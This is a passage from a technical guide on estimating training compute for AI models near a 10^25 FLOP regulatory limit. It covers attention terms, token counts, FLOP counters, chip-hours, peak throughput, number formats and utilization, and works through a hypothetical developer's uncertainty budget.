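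The correction could decide whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds a limit of 10^25 FLOP. In about half of its layers, each token can attend to up to 1,024 selected entries and a window of 128 tokens. At full capacity, ten such layers would add 0.3×10^24 FLOP over the run, enough to close the 3% gap to the limit. Short documents use less than the full capacity, but pre-training alone probably still took the model past 10^25 FLOP.

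Other omissions are usually smaller. The network's last step multiplies by a matrix with one row or column for every token in the vocabulary, and some parameter counts exclude it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives this matrix a separate term in the compute formula and shows that its share of compute shrinks as models grow. The table that turns input tokens into numbers takes practically no operations because it is only a lookup, so a developer should check which of the two its N includes.

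### Getting the inputs right

D is the number of tokens the model processed, which can be very different from the number in the dataset. One model in the European Commission's examples had a dataset of 61 billion tokens and went through it 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens. Using the dataset size would have made the estimate too low by a factor of 164. Modern developers often repeat some sources more than others, so there may be no single number of passes.

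The training log is usually the best record of the token count. Each training step processes one batch, so the developer can add up the batch sizes over all the steps. With a fixed batch of 100.6 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 trillion tokens should correspond to about 447,000 steps, which a reviewer can check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started with smaller batches and grew them to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens, so multiplying its number of steps by the maximum would overstate the total. Batch size does not affect the compute per token, so the log only has to show when the batch size changed.

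Batches can also contain padding, meaningless tokens that fill the gaps between documents and are processed like any others. DeepSeek kept padding to a negligible 0.01% or less in V4.1-Flash, but a developer that packs documents less carefully needs to measure its padding and check whether the token count includes it.

Changing the context length changes the attention term, so the developer should calculate that term for each stage of the run. Developers often pack several documents into one context and block attention between them, as DeepSeek did. In that case, S should be the document length rather than the nominal context length, averaged over tokens because long documents contain more of them. With nine documents of 1,000 tokens and one of 91,000, the average over tokens is about 83,000. Using the average over documents, which is 10,000, would make the attention term about eight times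 too small.

Some models have extra prediction heads, which learn to predict tokens further ahead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one. If such a head contains a full layer, it adds about 1/60 (1.7%) to the training compute of a 60-layer model, plus another multiplication by the vocabulary matrix. The published parameter count may or may not include the head. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek left the extra head out of the main run and trained a replacement afterwards, so that compute falls under a different line of the budget.

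Developers may also change the procedure during a run. When training became unstable, DeepSeek temporarily used an older copy of V4-Pro's parameters to choose the experts, which required an additional forward pass. A forward pass uses a third of the compute of an ordinary training step, so using this method for 3% of the tokens would add 1% to the total. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overall overhead as negligible but doesn't give the share of tokens, which the developer can get from the run's log.

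### Operation counters

Software can do part of this calculation. *FlopCounterMode*, a tool in the widely used AI programming framework PyTorch, intercepts each operation during a training step, reads the dimensions of the matrices and applies a stored formula. For example, it counts multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix as 2 × m × n × k FLOP. The tool follows the real program, so it can catch an extra prediction head or a frozen layer that someone forgot in a hand calculation, but it doesn't measure what the chip does.

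PyTorch's operation counter counts any operation it has no formula for as zero, unless the operation breaks down into others that do have formulas. This hardly matters for small steps such as rescaling numbers between layers, but it matters a great deal for custom code that combines many steps into one to save time, which developers of large models often write for the most compute-intensive parts. DeepSeek, for instance, built a single combined operation for the mixture-of-experts layers in V4, which contain most of the parameters. A counter with no formula for that operation would miss most of the training compute. Users can register their own formulas and list the unsupported operations the counter encountered, and a declaration based on the counter should include both.

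Counters can also overcount. In PyTorch 2.6, *flop_counter.py* counts attention between all pairs of tokens, although tokens attend only to earlier ones, which doubles the attention count. It also includes a recalculation of the attention scores in the backward pass, so it counts seven matrix products where the derivation above has six. Together, these make the attention count 2.3 times as large as in the formula. For the hypothetical developer, that would add more than 0.5×10^24 FLOP to the declaration, over half of the gap to the limit. The count also includes recomputed activations, which the developer has to subtract if the rule excludes them.

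A more basic mistake is to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result. A user pointed out this error in an early version of the counter in the forum thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*. In *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user found that PyTorch's separate profiling tool gave zero for many operations while counting simple additions. *Please Report Your Compute*, a commentary in a computing journal, warns that profilers sometimes count too much or too little.

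A counter seems more useful for checking the formula than for replacing it. The developer can run the counter for one step at each context length, add up the results from all the chips involved, and investigate any difference from the hand calculation.

### The pre-training line of the declaration

The hypothetical model has 60 billion active parameters and processed 20 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × (60×10^9) × (20×10^12) = 7.2×10^24 FLOP.

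Suppose the model has 50 layers with a width of 8,192 and uses full attention. For the first 18 trillion tokens, the average token was in a document of 5,000 tokens, so attention took 0.22×10^24 FLOP. The developer then switched to long documents for the last 2 trillion tokens, which raised the average to 37,000 and added 0.18×10^24 FLOP. A tenth of the tokens accounts for almost half of the attention compute. The total for the line is 7.6×10^24 FLOP.

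The attention term corrects a known error, so it belongs in the estimate and not in the ± figure. Declaring 7.2×10^24 FLOP would have overstated the gap to the limit by 0.4×10^24 FLOP.

After the correction, the developer assigns the line a standard uncertainty of 3%, made up as follows.

| Source of doubt (hypothetical) | Size of the doubt | Standard uncertainty, as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
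| Active parameters | ±2%, flat range | 1.1% |
| Tokens processed | ±3%, flat range | 1.7% |
| Document lengths in the attention term | 25% of that term, one standard deviation | 1.3% |
| Small operations without a formula | 0 to 1%, flat range | 0.3% |
| Unexplained difference from the counter | ±3%, flat range | 1.7% |
| **Combined** | | **3.0%** |

The parameter count is rounded to the nearest billion, and the engineers aren't sure whether it includes the input table. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that table would have about a billion parameters, or 1.7% of the total. A range of ±2% roughly covers both uncertainties. The token count is uncertain because the log has gaps in the early weeks, when the batch size was still growing, and because nobody measured the padding.

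The document lengths come from a sample of the training data. Very long documents are rare but contribute a lot to the average, so a different sample could give a noticeably different average. Even a 25% error in that average would change the whole line by only 1.3%. For the small operations, the developer adds 0.5%, the midpoint of the range, which leaves the line at 7.6×10^24 after rounding.

The last entry covers a 3% disagreement between the counter and the formula on a test step. It remained after corrections for how the counter treats attention, and the engineers couldn't find the reason. Some of it may already be included in the uncertainty about parameters, in which case 3% is slightly too cautious.

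If the five errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so the developer squares the entries, adds them and takes the square root. The result is 3.0%, or 0.23×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the gap to the limit. An exact parameter count and a complete log that fixed the number of tokens to within 0.3% would reduce the uncertainty to about 2.2%. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the disagreement with the counter, which the engineers could still resolve after training by checking the program operation by operation.

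## Chip-hours, peak throughput and number formats

The hypothetical developer can check its 7.6×10^24 FLOP for pre-training against a second estimate, which uses neither the model's design nor the token count. This hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieved on the model's own operations. Developers usually record the product of N and L in chip-hours, which they multiply by 3,600 to get chip-seconds.

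Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, OpenAI's image model from 2020, as an example. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and a 16-bit number format, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and estimated 8.1×10^21 FLOP. As an outsider, Epoch AI had to guess the format and utilization, but a developer should know both.

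Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method as the main one for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about the model. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts a rougher version, which multiplies chip-days by peak throughput and leaves out utilization. This assumes the chips always run at full speed, so it can show that a model is under a limit but not that it is over. For the hypothetical developer it gives 19.6×10^24 FLOP, almost twice the limit, so the developer also needs to know the utilization. Suppose its engineers have calculated from the training speed that utilization was 40%.

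### Chips and hours

Pre-training in the hypothetical case ran on 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips for 28 days, or 5.5 million chip-hours. The best record of this is usually the log from the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs. The log lists each job's start time, end time and machines. Invoices from a cloud company are harder for the developer to alter, but they cover everything the developer rented, which is often more than it used because large clusters keep spare machines to replace broken ones. If the developer had rented 8,704 chips and kept 512 as spares, its invoices would show 5.8 million chip-hours. At the same 40% utilization, that would add about 0.5×10^24 FLOP to the estimate, more than half of the gap to the limit.

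Idle time can be counted in either factor, as long as the chip-hours and the utilization cover the same chips and the same hours. Suppose the cluster was idle for one of the 28 days. If the engineers averaged utilization over all 28 days, the idle day has already lowered the average. If they averaged it only over the time spent training, the developer has to subtract that day from the chip-hours, or the estimate will be 3.7% too high.

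A long training run can appear in the log as many separate jobs. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, analysed 711 hours of a training run at Nvidia on 6,144 chips, which consisted of 174 jobs. They excluded jobs that used a different number of chips or lacked data. Those exclusions make sense in a study of efficiency, but a declaration would have to include the excluded jobs.

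Mistakes about units can be much larger. Many AI servers hold eight chips, so someone who reads server-hours as chip-hours gets an eighth of the true figure. A less obvious mistake is possible with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. According to *DIFFLET* (2026), a paper on running image and video models on that chip, each Trainium2 has eight physical cores, but the default setting pairs them into four logical cores. A log of logical core-hours therefore records four for every chip-hour. An accountant who knows only that the chip has eight cores would divide by eight and halve the total.

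When the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission lets developers apply the formula to each period in which the number is constant and add up the results. There could be many such periods, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips and the utilization instead of a log for every chip.

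Multiplying a run's average chip count by its average utilization can give the wrong total compute. Suppose a run used 10,000 chips at 30% utilization for its first half and 6,000 chips at 50% for its second. Each half did as much work as 3,000 chips at full speed. The averages are 8,000 chips and 40%, which multiply to 3,200 chips at full speed, 6.7% too many. Weighting the average utilization by chip-hours avoids this error. The developer needs only one more spreadsheet column and doesn't have to submit logs for individual chips.

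### Mixed fleets

Developers sometimes train one model on several types of chip. The Commission's formula then uses an average peak throughput, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same length of time, but can be far off if they don't.

Suppose 4,000 H100s, with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s each, run for 28 days, and 4,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s each, join them for the last seven. The Commission's average, which weights by chip count, is about 1,745 TFLOP/s. But the H100s account for four fifths of the chip-hours, so the average weighted by chip-hours is about 1,291 TFLOP/s. Even with the correct total of chip-hours, the Commission's average would make the estimate 35% too high. If the GB200s had run for 28 days and the H100s for seven, the estimate would be 21% too low.

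The developer can solve the problem by applying the Commission's rule about periods here too. In the first three weeks the fleet consists only of H100s, and in the last week both types run the whole time. It is simpler and safer to calculate chip-seconds × peak × utilization separately for each type and add the results. This also allows for different utilizations, which are likely when engineers have had years to tune their software for one chip and weeks for the other.

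### How a datasheet peak is calculated

Nobody measures the peak throughput on a datasheet. It is the product of the number of processing units on the chip, the operations each can do per clock cycle, and the maximum clock frequency. Pedersen and colleagues reproduce the H100's 16-bit figure:

132 units × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1,830 million cycles per second = 989 TFLOP/s

Most of the H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but the circuits that multiply matrices in 16 bits or fewer reach only 1,830 MHz. Calculating peak 16-bit throughput from the higher clock speed gives 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

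The choice of clock speed in the formula is partly a matter of convention. The web page *peak FLOPS* describes how suppliers calculated the peak of Nvidia's A100 when they reported results on a standard supercomputer benchmark. The chip's maximum clock is 1,410 MHz, but Nvidia formerly used 1,305 MHz, which the chip could sustain during the benchmark, and HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz. A lower peak makes the same measured speed look more efficient, so an efficiency figure is of little use in a declaration unless the developer also gives the peak used to calculate it.

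Some published peaks also assume sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero if two out of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, and the "sparse" peak counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the figure (see *peak FLOPS*). Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so the developer needs the dense peak. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is about 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same as its dense 8-bit peak. If that number appears in a declaration for a 16-bit run, a reviewer can tell that it's wrong, but not whether the developer used the sparse 16-bit peak or the dense 8-bit one.

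Erben and colleagues give ambiguous advice for models that do use this kind of sparsity. They want developers to count only operations on non-zero parameters, but also to use the peak throughput for the sparse mode. If they mean the doubled figure, and utilization is measured against the dense peak, the estimate would include the skipped operations.

Looking up a chip's peak throughput requires knowing the exact variant, not just the chip family. The research firm SemiAnalysis listed three variants of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with 16-bit peaks of 1,750 TFLOP/s (B100), 2,250 (B200) and 2,500 (GB200). They differ mainly in how much power they can draw and how well the system cools them. If a log records only "Blackwell", the highest possible peak is 43% above the lowest.

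Rounding also matters more near a limit. In one worked example, the Commission uses 300 TFLOP/s for the A100, whose published peak is 312. That 4% difference is harmless under the Commission's 30% error margin, but a 4% error in the hypothetical developer's pre-training figure would be 0.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the gap to the limit.

### What chips can sustain

Large matrix multiplications typically use so much power that a chip reaches its power limit and has to run below its maximum clock. Pedersen and colleagues ran 16-bit multiplications continuously on an H100 and found an average clock of 1,352 MHz, 74% of the 1,830 MHz used to calculate the published peak. At that clock, the chip could do at most about 730 TFLOP/s.

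Short tests miss much of this slowdown. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that a B200 runs 13–21% faster in the first few hundred milliseconds of heavy work than afterwards, because it briefly draws about 1,100 watts, exceeding its 1,000-watt limit. Even in that window, the clock ran at only about 1,390 MHz, while the B200's published 2,250 TFLOP/s would require about 1,860 MHz by the same calculation as for the H100.

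The highest public measurements for the B200 may be too high. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports 1,930 TFLOP/s in 16 bits, 3,851 in 8 bits and 7,700 in 4 bits. The 16-bit figure is 86% of the published peak, but it would need a clock of about 1,590 MHz, faster than Liu and colleagues saw even in the first moments. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's 16-bit result for the older H200 is another reason for caution, because it exceeds that chip's published dense peak.

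Tests on the B300, a later Blackwell variant, gave a much lower ceiling. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a stress test with very large matrices in which the chips were at their power limit almost all the time. Across matrix shapes, the median clock ranged from 1,174 down to 960 MHz and the median throughput from 1,366 down to 1,163 TFLOP/s, roughly half the 16-bit peaks Nvidia publishes for the B200 and GB200. Throughput per megahertz stayed at about 96–98% of the theoretical maximum for a Blackwell chip with 148 units. So the matrix circuits were busy nearly every cycle, and almost all of the shortfall came from the lower clock.

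The values in the matrices can affect a chip's measured throughput. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cites earlier work on the A100 in which multiplying random values took 67% more power than multiplying fixed ones. A benchmark that fills its matrices with a constant could therefore overstate the throughput a chip can sustain in real training.

The table compares published dense peaks with the 16-bit results for the H100 and B200. The figures for Google's and Amazon's chips come from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

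| Chip | Published 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Published 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 16-bit speed in tests, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | at most about 730, given the sustained clock |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,930, probably not sustainable |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | – | – |
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | 2,520 | – |

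Comparable public tests of the Google and Amazon chips seem to be scarce, which matters because developers use these chips at very large scale. The survey describes a cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that trains and serves Anthropic's Claude models. AMD is more open about the difference between peak and achievable throughput. *Posts by Ben Sander* describes how AMD measures "max-achievable" FLOP/s for its MI300X and MI325X chips in several formats, and gives the clock frequencies with the results.

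The hardware-based formula works even if the chip can't reach its stated peak. Utilization is achieved throughput divided by peak throughput, so the peak cancels out when the developer multiplies the two. In the hypothetical case, 40% of 989 TFLOP/s is 396 TFLOP/s per chip, which is also 54% of the 730 TFLOP/s that an H100 can sustain. Either pair gives the right total, but mixing them does not. If one engineer reported utilization as 54% of sustainable throughput and another multiplied that 54% by 989 TFLOP/s, the pre-training total would be 10.6×10^24 FLOP, and pre-training alone would appear to exceed the limit.

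The sustainable speed is still useful as a plausibility check. A developer that reported 60% utilization for a months-long run on B300s would need to explain the figure. A low figure is less suspicious, because software often uses new chips inefficiently. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that the B300 trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, only a third as fast as the older B200. The B300 was 16% faster on another image model, which relies on a few large matrix multiplications. Chip-hours and a datasheet alone therefore give little indication of how much computation took place.

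### Training in 16, 8 and 4 bits

A number format determines how many bits the computer uses for each number. Using fewer bits allows fewer distinct values, but the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles peak throughput. The GB200's peak throughput is 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, about 5,000 in 8-bit formats and about 10,000 in 4-bit formats.

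The measured gains are somewhat smaller. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues on large matrices, going from 16 to 8 bits made a GB200 about 1.84 times as fast, and going from 8 to 4 bits about 1.87 times. Part of the loss comes from scaling factors. Very short numbers cover such a narrow range that the chip stores a scaling factor for each block of them, which it also has to load and apply.

Training "in 4 bits" always involves some numbers in higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small language model trained using Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, for most of the large matrix multiplications. The developers kept the model's parameters in 16 bits and added up the small adjustments to them in 32 bits, because rounding would otherwise have erased many of the adjustments. They trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens this way, then continued in 16 bits towards a total of 6 trillion.

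The 4-bit stage was only about 20% faster overall than 16-bit training would have been, even though the peak is four times as high. If utilization would have been 40% in 16 bits, it was about 12% in 4 bits. Applying the 40% figure to the 4-bit peak would therefore overstate the stage's compute by a factor of 3.3.

Low-precision training has spread quickly. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still called 16 bits the industry standard, at least in public, and described 8-bit training as promising, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Nvidia published *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* the same year. The run on 6,144 GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues describe mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit operations. It used 4.4 million chip-hours, so it was not much smaller than the hypothetical run. But the best 4-bit training method isn't settled. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares competing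 recipes, and only on medium-sized models.

### How the rules count different formats

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, regardless of its number format. The Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree, and add that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Under this rule, the number format affects the hardware-based estimate only through the chip's peak throughput.

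MIRI's draft treaty instead counts either the operations in the format used or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion goes by the number of bits, as in the draft's rating of chips, this changes the total only for formats longer than 16 bits. An 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one, so for 8-bit runs the unconverted count is higher and applies. A run with 6×10^24 operations in 32 bits would count as 12×10^24 under MIRI's draft and as 6×10^24 under the Commission's guidelines. Few large developers would choose 32 bits for most of their training today, so the two rules will nearly always give the same total.

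The "whichever is higher" clause is still useful. Without it, a developer could switch from 16 to 8 bits, do twice as many operations under the same limit, and probably train a much more capable model. Counting all operations equally closes the same loophole with less text. The weak point of both rules is the assumption that an operation is worth about the same in any format. The evidence that Erben and colleagues mention compares 32 with 16 bits, and it may not apply at 4 bits, where rounding can harm training. In that case, an equal count would overstate what the model gained from training, which is the safer error for a ban.

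Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for experimental models such as BitNet that restrict parameters to one bit, which turns most multiplications into additions. They suggest that the 6 in the formula 6 × N × D could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models, because a 16-bit multiplication and addition take 38 times as much energy as the one-bit version. A treaty that counts operations shouldn't allow this adjustment, because an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. Dropping the multiplications might halve the count, but dividing it by 38 would reduce a pre-training figure of 7.6×10^24 FLOP to 0.2×10^24.

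### Runs that mix formats

If a developer changes format partway through a run, as the developers of Dory did, it can treat each stage separately, with its own chip-hours, peak and utilization. It is harder when formats alternate within every training step. Pedersen and colleagues then use an effective peak:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (sum over formats of operations ÷ peak)

The denominator is the time the chip would need at full speed. If an H100 did half of its operations in 16 bits and half in 8, the effective peak would be 1,319 TFLOP/s. The simple average of the two peaks, 1,484, is 12.5% too high, because the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half. (If the developer knows how the time is divided between formats at full speed, and not the operations, the simple weighted average is correct.)

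To use this formula, the developer has to know how many operations it did in each format, which it can only learn from the model's design. The hardware-based estimate is then no longer a fully independent check. The developer could instead start from the achieved throughput, which requires no peak figure, but achieved throughput usually depends on the model's design as well.

Nvidia's mixed-format run also shows that utilization alone can be misleading. While fixing problems, the engineers switched the whole run to 16 bits several times. Throughput per chip stayed about the same, but the reported utilization rose because they were now dividing by a lower peak throughput. A reviewer who saw only the percentages might conclude that the chips were doing more work.

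Sometimes the records don't separate the formats. A chip may train one model in 16 bits while it runs another in 8, and the usual monitoring tools can't measure how much of the activity belongs to each. For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput of the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total. This is a sensible first check, because if the total stays under the limit even with the highest possible peak, nobody has to sort out the formats. Under a ban, however, a total can't count as a violation if it exceeds the limit only because of a deliberately high assumption.

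### The hardware line of the example

The hypothetical developer's 5.5 million chip-hours equal 1.98×10^10 chip-seconds. At 989 TFLOP/s and 40% utilization, the hardware-based estimate is 7.8×10^24 FLOP, 3% above the architecture-based estimate of 7.6×10^24. If the 28 days include the repeated work after failures, which the developer declares separately as 0.2×10^24 FLOP, the two estimates agree almost exactly, though some of that agreement may be luck because the utilization figure is rounded.

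The table shows how this estimate changes when the utilization was calculated relative to a different peak from the one used in the estimate. All rows use the same chips and hours.

| Peak (hypothetical run) | Utilization | Result, in 10^24 FLOP | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 989 TFLOP/s, 16-bit | 40% | 7.8 | correct |
| 1,979 TFLOP/s, 8-bit | 20% | 7.8 | correct, same throughput |
| 1,070 TFLOP/s, wrong clock | 40% | 8.5 | 8% too high |
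| 989 TFLOP/s, 16-bit | 54%, as a share of the sustainable speed | 10.6 | false breach |
| 1,979 TFLOP/s, 8-bit | 40% | 15.7 | false breach |

The mistake in the last row is probably the easiest to make. An official who looks up the H100 may find 1,979 TFLOP/s first, and the advice to assume the smallest format leads to the same number. The resulting estimate, 15.7×10^24, is 57% over the limit, although the run was well under it. The official could notice the error without more records from the developer, because every chip would have had to sustain 792 TFLOP/s, which is more than an H100 can sustain in 16 bits. A twofold gap between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates is also a typical sign of a wrong format or a sparse peak.

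Such mistakes don't belong in the ± figure. The peak is a fixed number that the developer chooses and states, so its standard uncertainty is zero as long as the utilization refers to the same peak. If the developer can't establish which number format the run used, it should give two totals, 7.8×10^24 and 15.7×10^24, as it would for an ambiguous counting rule.

Suppose the chip-hours in the scheduler's log and the invoices still disagree by up to 2% in either direction after the developer has removed the spare machines. Treated as a uniform distribution, this gives a standard uncertainty of 1.2%, or 0.09×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the gap to the limit. Most of the remaining uncertainty in the hardware-based estimate comes from the 40% utilization figure. If the true utilization were 42%, the estimate would rise by 0.4×10^24 FLOP, over four times the uncertainty from the chip-hours.

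## Measuring utilization

Engineers use "utilization" for three different quantities, so the hypothetical developer's 40% could refer to any of them. Only one fits a rule that excludes recomputation.

### Three meanings of the word

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) covers only the operations that the model's design requires. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

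MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak throughput

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also includes operations that the chips repeat, mainly to recompute activations. The gap between HFU and MFU grows as the developer recomputes more. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for a trillion-parameter model that recomputed only selected activations. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, HFU is a third higher than MFU.

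The "GPU utilization" shown in monitoring tools is the share of time the chip was busy with anything. It can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that is mostly waiting for data from memory still counts as busy.

At full speed, the hypothetical developer's 8,192 H100s would have done 19.6×10^24 FLOP in 28 days. Suppose the run repeated every forward pass and the monitoring tool showed 95% utilization.

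| Figure used (hypothetical) | Result, in 10^24 FLOP | |
|---|---|---|
| MFU, 40% | 7.8 | correct if the rule excludes recomputation |
| HFU, 53% | 10.5 | correct if the rule counts recomputation |
| "GPU utilization", 95% | 18.6 | far too high under any rule |
| 30% | 5.9 | far too low |

The last row is what happens if someone takes the 40% for HFU and removes recomputation that it never included.

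Pedersen and colleagues found this kind of gap in an Nvidia run that trained a video-generating model on 256 GB200 chips. The training software reported 26% utilization, while measurements on the chips showed 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. They treat the 26% as an error, which makes sense if the aim is to see how busy the hardware is, but under the European Commission's counting rule it would be the right figure to declare.

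### Why chips fall short of their peak

Some calculations need so much data for so little arithmetic that the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Chips also spend time exchanging results. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, describes setups in which a model's experts are spread over several eight-chip servers and this exchange takes 30–50% of each training step. In racks that connect 72 chips with fast links, the bottleneck often moves to the CPUs that send the chips instructions.

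Developers often divide a large model's layers among groups of chips, which work like an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the share of time lost as

(P − 1) ÷ (P + M − 1)

for P groups and a batch cut into M pieces. With 16 groups and 64 pieces, the chips are idle 19% of the time. With 256 pieces, this falls to 6%. More elaborate schedules can shrink the gaps further.

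In mixture-of-experts models, the router may send far more tokens to some experts than to others, and the chips with less work wait for the busiest ones. A slow machine has the same effect, since a training step normally ends only when the slowest chip has finished. Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, therefore graded its machines and trained on the best 16 of the 18 in each rack, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

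Small software problems can affect utilization as much as any of this. Reflection shortened its training steps by 10% by replacing one routine that had been crowding out communication. In a robotics run at Nvidia, someone had left a debugging setting on, and utilization rose 2.5-fold when the team removed it, even though the model still needed the same operations per token. A utilization figure borrowed from a similar run can therefore be badly wrong even if the model and chips are identical.

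### Published values

Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for language models, based on work from 2022. Epoch AI uses 30–50% for large runs and estimates a value from comparable models when a developer reports none. These ranges are wide. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and the simple formula puts its compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. This would take 45 days at 60% utilization and 136 days at 20%.

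Recent figures for newer chips and shorter number formats are often near or below the bottom of these ranges. The percentages for the two benchmark models in the table are the throughput that *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports, divided by the published dense peak for the format.

| Model | Chips | Format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% at steady speed, 18% on average |
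| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 18% |

The benchmarks forced the router to give every expert the same amount of work, so real training runs would probably be slower. Beam is the only real run in the table, and it has the lowest 16-bit figure.

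Switching DeepSeek-V3 from 16 to 8 bits made training on GB200 chips 22% faster, but the chips' peak speed doubled, so utilization fell from 34% to 21%. Some papers avoid this drop by always dividing by the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports utilization this way for GB200s, with 43.6% in 16 bits and 63–88% in 4 bits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* does the same for its 8-bit runs. This is a fair way to compare speeds, but anyone who multiplied the 88% by the chip's 4-bit peak would get four times the true compute.

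Low values are also common on older chips. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25% across 608 training jobs on Nvidia's own H100s. The largest jobs, on 5,888 chips, averaged 14%. MFU can be much lower outside language models. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, reports 1.43% for its baseline model, which spends little time on large matrix multiplications.

### Why MFU gives no independent check

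If the utilization in the hardware-based estimate is an MFU, it already contains the number of operations per token, and the rest cancels out:

chip-seconds × peak × (tokens × operations per token) ÷ (chip-seconds × peak) = tokens × operations per token

The result is the architecture-based estimate again. In the hypothetical case, the engineers calculated the 40% utilization from the training speed, so the close agreement between 7.8×10^24 and 7.6×10^24 FLOP is much less reassuring than it looks. If their count of active parameters were off by 10%, both estimates would be off by about 10% and would still agree.

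Beam's published figures allow the same exercise. Reflection had the cluster for 21.9 days, used it for other purposes for 1.7 of them, and spent 77% of the time on steps that contributed to the final model. With an average MFU of 18%, the hardware formula gives 3.6×10^24 FLOP if the 77% applies to all 21.9 days, and 3.3×10^24 if it applies to the remaining 20.2. The simple formula, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, also gives 3.3×10^24. The match suggests 20.2 days is the right period, but it can't confirm the parameter count, because Reflection used that count to calculate the MFU.

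The comparison can therefore catch mistakes about time, chips and tokens, but not mistakes about the model, which can be large. One Nvidia job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the company, but Pedersen and colleagues measured 26% on the chips. The software's formula did not account for the model compressing its data to a quarter of the width before passing it to the experts. Correcting this lowered the MFU to 18%.

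Averaging the two estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove an error common to both. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't justify claiming a smaller uncertainty.

MFU inherits the conventions of the count as well as its errors, and attention is where these differ most:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves attention out. This made a difference of only about 2% in pre-training. Reported MFU then fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained with a context of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, and part of that drop probably comes from the missing attention operations.
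- *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, counts attention only to earlier tokens, as in the formula for the hypothetical model.
- *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts attention between all pairs of tokens, which gives 57.9 billion operations per token. Counting only earlier tokens would give 51.5 billion and reduce the 43.6% to 38.7%.

A declaration therefore has to give the formula for operations per token along with the utilization and the peak.

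### Measurements that don't rely on the formula

Nvidia's chips have a built-in counter for the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are active. Pedersen and colleagues calculate utilization by multiplying this share by the actual clock frequency and dividing by the maximum frequency, which requires no information about the model.

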